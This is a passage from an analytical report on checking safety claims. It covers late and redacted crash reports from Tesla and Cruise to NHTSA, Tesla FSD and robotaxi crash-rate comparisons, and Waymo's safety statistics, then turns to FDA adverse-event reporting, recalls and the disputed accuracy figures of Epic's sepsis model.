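The list of late reports in NHTSA's September 2025 letter offers a rough test of that explanation. Many of the report numbers are nearly consecutive, such as those from 10012 to 10023. If NHTSA numbers reports in the order they arrive, Tesla filed them in batches. This could happen if Tesla repaired a broken data feed and worked through the backlog, or if it had let reports pile up. The list also includes several numbers between 6375 and 6399, and Cruise's report on its October 2023 crash is number 6395. If all companies share one sequence, as this suggests, Tesla filed some of the late reports in the autumn of 2023 and others much later, so either the fault lasted a long time or it was not the only cause.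 An analyst could check this against the submission dates in NHTSA's public data.

On October 10, 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a revised letter that dropped an earlier request for a list of unreported crashes known from customers' claims. NHTSA instead asked how Tesla handles crashes it learns of through complaints and lawsuits, especially when Tesla's own data does not confirm them. If Tesla waits for its telematics to confirm a customer's account, a fault that kept the crash out of the telematics could also leave the customer's account unconfirmed.

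NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, which The Independent had covered under a headline saying that Tesla blamed a drunk driver. NHTSA wrote that it understood that Tesla had found some data sources were not picking up incidents as intended and had begun going back through older data. It asked whether that review was finished, and whether Tesla believed its reporting might still be incomplete for any source.

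The revised letter moved the deadline for Tesla's answers from November 6 to November 21, 2025. Tesla could face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer, with a maximum of about $139 million. NHTSA did not conclude in either letter that Tesla had broken the order, and intent is unproven.

### Tesla's withheld narratives

Tesla has also claimed the narratives of its crash reports as confidential business information, so outsiders see only the coded fields, such as the date, speed and injury severity. This matters because the narrative is where a detail like the dragging of the pedestrian in the Cruise case belongs.

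The policy changed for robotaxis in May 2026, when the narratives of 17 crashes became public. In at least two of them, a remote operator was driving the car. A reader who had seen only the coded fields would probably have blamed the software for these crashes, or counted them in its record, without knowing that a human had taken over. The narratives may therefore make the software look better, but they also show that the robotaxis sometimes relied on remote drivers and that those drivers crashed. Tesla was still redacting the narratives for its driver-assistance systems that autumn.

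When The Washington Post sued for crash records, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use such details to judge how each version of its technology performed. This is a plausible reason to withhold a software version, but a weaker one for withholding a plain account of what a car did on a public road, which other robotaxi companies have published. Tesla made its confidentiality claims openly under a rule that allows them, so any intent to mislead is unproven.

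### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

Sometimes the parties dispute whether the data exists. In 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. Their side wanted the car's record of the crash, which would show what its cameras and software had detected. Tesla said for years that it did not have the record.

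The Washington Post reported that the plaintiffs then hired a hacker who specialises in Tesla's systems. He examined a copy of the data from the car's Autopilot computer and found signs that the car had sent the record to Tesla's servers shortly after the crash. Tesla then found its own copy. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company had been "clumsy" with the data but denied that it had done anything improper.

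In August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million in damages against it. The verdict concerned a defect in the car and a failure to warn about it, so it did not settle the allegation that Tesla deliberately hid the data. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

When a company reports data as unavailable, it may mean that the car never recorded the data, that someone deleted it, or that an employee looked in one place and found nothing. An auditor should ask which of these happened and request the car's upload log, because a car can keep a trace of a file after the file itself is gone.

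### Signs to check in any report

An analyst who has only the report can still look for signs that it needs a closer look.

Delay is the easiest problem to measure, but a report filed on time, as Cruise's one-day report was, may still be poor. A long wait before the company learned of the crash suggests poor monitoring. If the company knew and still took a long time to report, whoever had the information needs to explain why.

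The source of notice stated in a crash report helps when comparing it with other evidence. Tesla's late reports list sources such as "Data Privacy Request", "Employee Verbal Notification" and "NTSB". The last suggests that Tesla heard about a crash from federal investigators rather than from its own car. One such entry may be bad luck, but a company that often learns of serious crashes from outsiders is probably missing milder ones that no outsider would report to it.

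An analyst can find changes in severity by comparing versions of the same report. The last digit of the report number identifies the version. Raising the severity is often legitimate, because an injury that first seemed minor can turn out to be serious. Cruise first graded the October crash as minor and raised it to the highest level within two hours. An increase that follows a lawsuit or a news story deserves more suspicion. So does an update that adds nothing after newspapers have reported new facts, as happened with Cruise's ten-day report.

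The omission of post-crash movement is the hardest sign to spot, because the narrative may end at the impact. The analyst should look for a statement of where the vehicle came to rest and how it got there. If there isn't one, the police report or a bystander's photograph may show the resting place. If the vehicle came to rest more than a few feet from the point of impact, the analyst should ask the company for its speed from first contact until someone switched the vehicle off.

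## Checking a claimed crash rate

Even when every crash report is accurate, a company can still mislead people with the rate it calculates from them. A claim that software is several times safer than human drivers rests on a formula like this one:

times safer = (baseline crashes ÷ baseline miles) ÷ (the system's crashes ÷ the system's miles)

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 30 crashes in 10 million city miles, or 3 per million, while human drivers in the same city have 6 per million. The fleet is twice as safe, but the company can make it look safer still without reporting a false number. If it counts only the 10 crashes in which an air bag went off and leaves the human figure unchanged, the fleet looks six times as safe. If it adds 10 million motorway miles with 2 crashes, its rate falls to 1.6 per million and the fleet looks almost four times as safe. It can also keep its original rate and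 compare it with a national average of 9 per million for human drivers, which makes the fleet look three times as safe.

Companies can also advertise miles per crash instead of crashes per mile, which makes improvements hard to compare. Waymo explains on its safety page that an increase of 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 50% if the starting figure is 250,000, but by only 25% if it is 750,000.

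### Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief told investors that a car on Full Self-Driving (FSD) was ten times safer. In November Elon Musk used a chart to tell shareholders that FSD meant "85% less crashes", or about seven times safer. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method behind these numbers, and ten of them called the result misleading marketing. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal then wrote to NHTSA, listing four problems and asking it to examine the claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

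The largest known error concerns what counts as a crash. Tesla counts a crash of one of its own cars as "major" only if an air bag or another single-use restraint deploys. For the US average, it divides national mileage by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger car needed a tow. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an air bag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using air-bag crashes for both Tesla and the US average, and Tesla's tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. Reuters found that Tesla still uses the mismatched comparison to claim a sevenfold advantage, which would fall to a little over twofold if reduced by the same factor.

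Tesla argues that the tow-away sample comes closest to its own definition among the three federal sources it considered. Police-reported crashes are mostly milder (about 72% involve only property damage), and the third source covers only deaths. This is a fair reason to pick the sample, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used every crash in it, since the same data identify the ones in which air bags deployed.

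The letter's second complaint is that Teslas are newer than most cars. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have features such as automatic emergency braking. Nobody has measured how much safer this makes FSD look, but two comparisons give a rough range. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims whose results imply that human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than human-driven cars in general. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European approval of FSD, suggests a much bigger effect. It reports that early human-driven Teslas without active safety features had two to three times as many major crashes per mile as later human-driven ones, though owners of old Teslas may drive differently from owners of new ones.

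Third, Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla says five seconds gives a driver time to notice a hazard and take over. Philip Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, replies that drivers facing an unexpected danger can take much longer. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the shorter window leaves out. Tesla could publish the number, because it already has to identify crashes within the 30-second window to report them.

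A violent crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. The number of crashes lost this way is again unknown, but it would have to be large to change the overall rate much. Tesla's European evidence includes 382 major crashes on FSD in North America between January and October 2025, so 20 missing ones would raise the rate by about 5%. Missing crashes would affect a count of deaths far more, but Tesla does not publish one separately.

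### What Tesla's better evidence supports

Comparing Teslas on FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves removes the air-bag mismatch and much of the age gap. Tesla calls this the "most direct and statistically valid comparison", and it shows a much smaller advantage for FSD. Tesla's figures from November 2025 gave 8.9 million miles per major crash on FSD, 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features and 1.5 million for the US average. Koopman calculated from these that FSD drove 5.9 times as many miles per major crash as the US average, but only 1.8 times as many as the manually driven Teslas.

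The European evidence also breaks the comparison down by road type. On each type, cars on FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major crashes than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The breakdown matters because highways, where crashes are rarer per mile, made up 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual ones.

Readers can use Tesla's tables to calculate how much the company would have overstated FSD's advantage if it had ignored the mix of roads. On all roads combined, FSD had 0.20 major crashes per million miles and manual driving had 0.51, so FSD's rate was 61% lower. If the manually driven cars had covered the same mix of roads as the cars on FSD, their rate would have been 0.39, and FSD's would have been 49% lower.

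Even the 49% figure reflects more than the software's performance. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and Reuters cites research showing that they often avoid such systems in complicated traffic. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, congestion, time of day or difficult manoeuvres, and that its results are associations rather than proof of cause. It also says that it spent several months checking the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Every FSD mile had a human supervisor, so the figures measure a driver and software working together. They are reasonable evidence that this combination has about half as many serious crashes as manual driving in similar Teslas, but they don't support the claim of "seven times safer than a human".

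The senators alleged that Tesla "may have intentionally chosen" the misleading tow-away figure. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Tesla says on its method page that its assumptions could skew the US average in either direction, but that the benefit of FSD is still "clear and undeniable." It also discloses the tow-away source there, which counts somewhat against an intent to deceive, though few people who heard "ten times safer" on an earnings call will have read the page.

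### Fourteen robotaxi crashes in Austin

Some of Tesla's critics have made similar mistakes in the other direction. By mid-January 2026, the company's robotaxis in Austin had been in 14 reported crashes. Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric cars, estimated that the robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's own safety data, a typical human driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Electrek concluded that the robotaxis crashed nearly four times as often as people, and Gioino (2026) repeated the calculation in a Fortune article, *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*.

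At the time, Tesla was still withholding the narratives of these crashes, so critics could not see what had happened. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the 17 narratives that Tesla released in May, including those for all 14 crashes in the February calculation. In four of the 14, the robotaxi was standing still. An SUV crept into the back of one at a red light, a pedicab clipped another's mirror, a scooter bumped one from behind, and a city bus scraped one with a bicycle rack. Without those four, the rate is one crash per 80,000 miles, still almost three times the human figure.

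But excluding blameless crashes is fair only if they're excluded for human drivers too. Human drivers also get hit while waiting at red lights, and Tesla's figure for them includes collisions regardless of who was at fault.

The bigger difference is in severity. A robotaxi firm may have to report a scraped mirror, while Tesla's European evidence defines a minor collision as one that changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. A car that backs into a pole at 1 mph, as one robotaxi did, can hardly meet that definition, and neither can one whose mirror brushes a parked tow truck at 4 mph. Waymo's data suggest that such contacts are common. In 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph.

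The narratives give the robotaxi's speed but not its change in speed, so nobody can apply Tesla's definition exactly. Perhaps four of the 14 crashes could meet it: a remote operator drove a robotaxi into a fence at 8 mph, another robotaxi hit a metal chain at 6 mph, a reversing car struck one in a car park, and an SUV rear-ended one as it crept forward, after which the safety monitor sought medical attention.

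| Crashes counted | Number | Miles per crash | Rate against one per 229,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those reported | 14 | 57,000 | 4.0 times |
| Excluding robotaxis struck while stopped | 10 | 80,000 | 2.9 times |
| Those that might meet Tesla's definition of a minor collision | About 4 | 200,000 | 1.1 times |

With only four crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about one per 78,000 miles to one per 730,000, so the last row doesn't show that the robotaxis drive as well as people.

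The human figure is also unreliable because Tesla never counted minor collisions across the country. Instead, it multiplied its US average for major crashes by the ratio of minor to major crashes among manually driven Teslas. If the tow-away mismatch makes the major-crash rate three times too high, the minor-collision rate is too high by the same factor, and human drivers have a minor collision only about once every 690,000 miles. The robotaxis would then look more than three times worse again, even in the last row.

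Gioino describes Tesla's last published total, about 700,000 miles through November, as paid miles. At least six of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger on board. If the total leaves out miles driven between rides while the crash count includes crashes during them, the calculation overstates the crash rate. But a safety monitor was in the car throughout, and the data leave out crashes the monitor prevented.

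Gioino also gives a harsher comparison, in which the robotaxis crash about eight times as often as human drivers, whose rate Gioino puts at one crash every 500,000 miles. That baseline seems to count crashes rather than the vehicles involved in them. According to Waymo's page, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. This is one crash per 540,000 miles, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so a given vehicle was in one about every 300,000 miles. The second figure is the right comparison for a fleet that counts every crash any of its cars is in. Using it reduces "eight times" to about five, before any allowance for minor crashes not reported to the police.

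A better comparison is with another robotaxi firm under the same reporting rules. EV Powered puts Waymo at one reported crash per 98,000 miles. Tesla's 14 crashes would make its rate about 1.7 times Waymo's, though the range that allows for chance runs from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, which just includes Waymo's rate. Waymo's cars, unlike Tesla's, had no monitors in them, so the comparison unfairly favors Tesla.

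There is no evidence that the critics meant to mislead anyone, and Tesla had withheld the facts they needed. After Tesla released those facts, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* acknowledged that the software was not at fault in most of the crashes.

### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's latest results, published in September 2026, cover 270 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

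Waymo reports that over the first 220.6 million miles, its cars were in 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.91 for human drivers. For crashes in which any vehicle's air bag deployed, the rates were 0.30 and 1.68. Waymo takes its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA and the human ones from police records in the places where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Human drivers had 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix, so a company could improve its result considerably by comparing its Phoenix cars with San Francisco's drivers.

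Police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers, whereas a robotaxi firm has to report even small ones. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 73% lower instead of 82%. Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit its cities. However, it makes no such adjustment for air-bag crashes and still finds 82% fewer of them than for human drivers.

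Waymo researchers led the main peer-reviewed papers behind the method, published in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but anyone can download Waymo's mileage by city, a map of where the cars drove, and the NHTSA report number and Waymo's classification for each crash. A researcher can look up the same crashes in NHTSA's public data and recalculate the rates.

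Both the mileage and the crash reports still come from Waymo. The result would disappear only if Waymo had reported fewer than one in five of its air-bag crashes or overstated its mileage more than fivefold. Omitting that many crashes would be hard to hide from the other drivers, police and insurers involved.

Insurance claims are another check because they do not depend on anyone calling the police. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering more than 25 million miles, found that Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with newer human-driven cars, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

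The remaining disputes are mostly about what the comparison means. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo argues that this is the right baseline for measuring its effect on road safety today, and it is a reasonable one for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful taxi driver would want a different baseline, but Waymo says that nobody has good mileage data for sober drivers alone.

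Waymo also doesn't adjust for time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. Its cars sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure, but this can't explain the drop in air-bag crashes. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, to match police records, which would not count such a vehicle. But this also leaves out any crash that a Waymo car caused by making someone else swerve.

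The results don't yet cover freeways, or deaths as a separate category, for which Waymo says it has not driven far enough. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

Waymo words its publicity less carefully than its papers. In its September announcement, it said that "at least 841 people" avoided injury. Waymo used the human rate to estimate that it had avoided 841 injury crashes, and assumed that each would have injured at least one person. That estimate could be too high as well as too low, so it cannot support "at least".

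### The dispute over mileage

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash rate because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. For most other companies, the public has a count of crashes but not the mileage needed to calculate a rate. The senators want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, as well as the data and method behind any public safety claim.

In May 2026, NHTSA declined to require mileage data, arguing that it would "alter the focus and burdens" of a scheme meant for finding defects. The agency's staff can ask for mileage once they open a follow-up investigation. One commenter raised misleading marketing of driver-assistance systems, and NHTSA answered that this was outside the scope of the proceeding. When Reuters asked about Tesla's safety claims, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment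 and has brought no enforcement action against Tesla.

An investigator may not need the fleet's mileage to examine one strange crash, because a car that drives into a fire engine has a problem however far the fleet has travelled. Patterns are much harder to find without mileage. If a firm files 20 crash reports in January and 40 in June, its software may have got worse, or its fleet may have driven three times as far and become safer per mile. NHTSA can ask which it was, but only after deciding that the increase deserves an investigation.

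*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses crash reports alone to compare the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. The comparison covers every company that files reports, and could show, for example, that one kind of crash makes up an unusually large share of the total. But a fleet with twice as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix, so the method cannot show whether a fleet is safe.

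Voluntary publication isn't enough, because a company with a poor crash rate has good reason to keep its mileage private. NHTSA's argument about the burden of reporting mileage is also weak for Waymo and Tesla. Waymo already publishes mileage by city, and Tesla's European evidence lists miles by road type and quarter, to the exact mile. Reporting would be harder for carmakers that receive little data from their vehicles. Companies would also need to break down their mileage by road type, since a single figure for all roads would make a company with many highway miles look safer than it is.

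## Checking adverse-event reports and accuracy figures for medical AI

Medical software errors can be harder to notice than robotaxi crashes, which cause visible damage and usually involve another driver who can complain. When the software gives a wrong answer, the only sign may be a patient who gets worse, and hospital patients get worse for many reasons. To judge the software, outsiders have the adverse-event reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database, and accuracy figures that usually come from the vendor. MAUDE doesn't show how often a device was used, so its reports can't be turned into a rate, just as a crash count can't without mileage.

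### Who has to report what

Under FDA rules, a manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either one if it happened again. The reporting deadline is five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

Hospitals have a narrower reporting duty. They must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, but a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. They don't have to report malfunctions, and doctors' private practices are exempt altogether. For most injuries, the FDA therefore depends on the manufacturer to pass on the hospital's report.

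Few reports come from hospitals directly. Of 266 reports in MAUDE on machine-learning devices between 2015 and October 2021, manufacturers filed 241, hospitals and other care facilities filed 11, and the other 14 were voluntary.

These duties apply only to software that counts as a medical device, so a hospital generally doesn't have to tell the FDA when its AI scribe records a symptom the patient never mentioned.

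### Why a wrong prediction often leaves no trace

Suppose software that screens head scans for bleeding misses a bleed. The scan waits in the ordinary queue, a radiologist reads it three hours later, and the patient suffers damage that faster treatment might have prevented. The hospital's review will probably describe a late reading by a busy department. The approved uses of such devices leave the diagnosis to the clinician, who stays responsible even if the software was wrong, so the review can omit the software's failure without anyone trying to hide it.

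One death reported in MAUDE shows how hard it is to assign blame. A cardiac ultrasound failed to show a leaking heart valve, treatment came late, and the patient died. According to the report, the user had chosen their own imaging settings instead of the manufacturer's. Those settings may fully explain why the scan missed the leak, but nobody can check that from the report.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, describe a similar case from 2019. HeartFlow's software, which estimates blood flow in the heart, gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, then concluded that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues treat this as over-reporting. But if the analyst's work was part of the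 service the hospital bought, the wrong result was still a product failure.

Some faults don't show up in any single case. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that patient may just be the one in five expected to be healthy. Babic and colleagues imagine 100 patients who all score 80%, though only 30 have the disease. The software is badly wrong, but only someone who compares all 100 scores with the outcomes can tell, and no one has to file a report about an average. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without filing a report.

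### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues started from the roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Their final dataset links 823 devices to 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023. Of these reports, 857 describe malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths.

A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor together account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. (According to the paper's text, fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but the four largest product categories in its table make up only 82%.) These two products may have more reports because their makers are unusually diligent about reporting or because far more people use them, so they are not necessarily worse than the rest.

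Many reports also lack basic facts. The date of the event is missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Whether the reporter was a health professional is missing from 73%, compared with 43% in general. None of the 943 reports says where the event happened. A missing location matters more for AI than for most devices, because software that works well in one hospital can fail in another with different patients. Some of the gaps don't look deliberate. In one report on the glucose monitor, the manufacturer wrote that the user had refused to help it troubleshoot.

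The 266 earlier reports suggest that MAUDE mostly captures failures that people would notice in any machine. One mammography device accounted for 184 of them. In 82% of the reports, the main problem was the data going into the algorithm, such as a scan that stopped halfway. Only 25 reports, or 9%, described the algorithm producing a wrong result. The more likely explanation for this low share is that a wrong score is harder to notice than a stuck scanner, though it may be that algorithms are seldom wrong.

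Mistakes in using the devices led to only 7% of the reports, but 56% of those reports described harm to a patient, compared with 13% of the reports about device faults. An analyst who ranks problems by frequency would put the more dangerous group near the bottom.

A low count can also hide a serious fault. Babic and colleagues found only two reports on a system that lets staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. A single entry in MAUDE can also cover several events, because the FDA lets manufacturers of many devices report certain malfunctions in grouped summaries.

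### Misfiled deaths and late reports

Whoever files a report classes the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction, so an analyst who searches only for deaths will miss those filed under another class. Researchers used software to search MAUDE's reports on all medical devices up to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired" in reports not classed as deaths. They read a random sample of 1,000 of the reports the search found, and in 23% of them the patient had died. That percentage applies only to reports with suspicious wording. AHRQ PSNet's *Reporting of death in US Food and Drug Administration medical device adverse*, a summary on a federal patient-safety site, gives the more useful figure: about 17% of all events in which a patient died were filed under another class.

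Some of those classifications may be right. A report belongs in the death category only if the device may have contributed to the death, and a patient with a faulty pump can die of cancer. Reports can also be wrongly classed as deaths. Both deaths in Babic and colleagues' data involved users of the glucose monitor, and there was no sign that the monitor played a part in either. By contrast, an anonymous report among the earlier 266 described software that lowered patients' blood sugar too aggressively, and mentioned a death. It was classed as "other", and the manufacturer could not confirm the events. No one has proved that any of these reports was misclassified on purpose.

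HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) describes a study in which Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million initial adverse-event reports that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022. Most arrived on time, but about 9% came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The study covers devices of every kind, so it doesn't show whether makers of AI devices report more or less promptly than others. Someone assessing a new AI device should still expect reports of events from its first year to keep arriving after the year ends.

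### The dispute over a surgical navigation system

In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years. Before the change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), which draws on a Reuters investigation.

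Two people who had strokes sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One claims that the product was "arguably safer" before the change. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, and its report, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, notes that FDA reports aren't meant to establish causes.

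The figures average fewer than three reports a year before the change and about 25 a year after it. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation did not change. Integra is therefore right that the reports don't prove its software hurt anyone, but they don't rule that out either. An investigator would need the number of operations with each version of the software, and any logs showing where the system placed the instrument on screen. The dispute is about the cause of the injuries, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the company withheld reports.

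### Recalls as a second source

A recall is a useful check on adverse-event reports because the company has acknowledged a problem. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for devices cleared through the 510(k) route in general. Most AI devices take this route, which doesn't require a company to test the device on patients first.

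Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and those from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. But their analysis didn't separate standalone software from software combined with hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, report that among 903 devices, companies had recalled 12% of those that combined software with hardware and only 2% of the standalone programs. If listed companies make more of the devices with hardware, that could explain part of their higher recall rate.

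The link between missing evidence and recalls is also weaker than it first looks. Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences, devices whose documents did not say whether a study existed had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference in risk.

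For 826 of the 903 devices, Ren and colleagues found no reports in MAUDE and no safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Companies had nevertheless recalled 22 of those devices, about half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. Some of these recalls may show the system working well, with a company finding a bug before it hurt anyone. The researchers also searched by company and device name, so they may have missed reports that misspelled either one. Even so, a buyer should not take an empty search result as evidence that a device is safe.

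### Harm that hospitals miss

A hospital can report an injury only if it has recorded it. A July 2025 audit of harm to Medicare patients by the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' incident systems had missed half of the events. Staff often did not consider the event to be harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. Some hospitals used narrow definitions of harm. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record.

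The audit was not about AI, but underreporting should be at least as bad with AI, because staff who miss a fall or an infection are unlikely to spot a wrong risk score. The auditors had clinicians review patients' records instead of waiting for reports. Estimating how many reports are missing also starts with a second source of this kind. The reasons staff gave sound more like habit than concealment. The motive for defining harm narrowly is harder to judge, since a narrow definition saves work and also makes the hospital look safer. Some staff may also fear blame, which is a reason to legally protect people who report errors.

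### The Epic sepsis model

Accuracy figures avoid some of these problems because they cover every patient, not just the cases someone noticed. But whoever calculates them must decide what counts as a correct prediction, and when. The best-studied example is a tool from Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals. Epic released the tool in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection involved in about one in three US hospital deaths.

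Researchers usually score such tools by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a sepsis tool, AUROC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect.

Epic's information sheet reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays, reported an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in nearly one in five stays, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

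The two sides had measured different things. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's hospital, Malcom reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis but had chosen a definition with little clinical meaning. This is a favourable definition in the sense used in the first section's list, but there is no evidence that Epic chose it to mislead anyone. Billing codes are also easy to extract, which is a good enough reason for an engineer to use them.

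Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the Michigan scenario lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning" that hospitals need to do first, and that other research had reached different results. Later tests showed that tuning matters, but if every hospital has to tune the tool before it works, a buyer can't rely on Epic's range, which came from three other hospitals. Michigan's result was not a fluke. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies with more than 900,000 patients or stays and got an average of 0.65. Results varied so much between hospitals that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

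### How late predictions raise the score

The tool updates its score every 20 minutes, and antibiotics are one of its inputs. A hypothetical patient has a score of 3 at 9:00 a.m., below the 6 required for an alert. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. By 10:30 the score has risen to 9, partly because of the order, and at noon the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The tool would be credited with 90 minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert.

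Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan to measure how much the AUROC depends on which predictions are counted. It was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they stopped counting once the patient met the definition of sepsis. When they also stopped at the first sign that a clinician had acted (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test), it fell to 0.47.

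The rows below show the effect for 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. The numbers are rounded but close to what the Michigan results imply. In each row, the tool also raises a false alarm for 200 of the 950 patients who never develop sepsis.

| Predictions counted | Sepsis patients flagged, out of 50 | Share of sepsis patients flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
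| The whole stay | 40 | 80% | 17% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 19 | 38% | 9% |
| Before a clinician acted | 10 | 20% | 5% |

The tool and the patients are the same in every row. A vendor who reported the first row could say the tool catches four out of five cases. In the last row, it flags 20% of the patients who will develop sepsis and 21% of those who won't, so an alert doesn't help the doctor identify who will develop it.

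Press coverage made the figures harder to follow. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, wrote that the tool "correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time" over the whole hospital stay, which treats the AUROC as a share of patients. At Michigan's alert threshold, the tool actually flagged 79% of sepsis cases, and most of its alerts were false.

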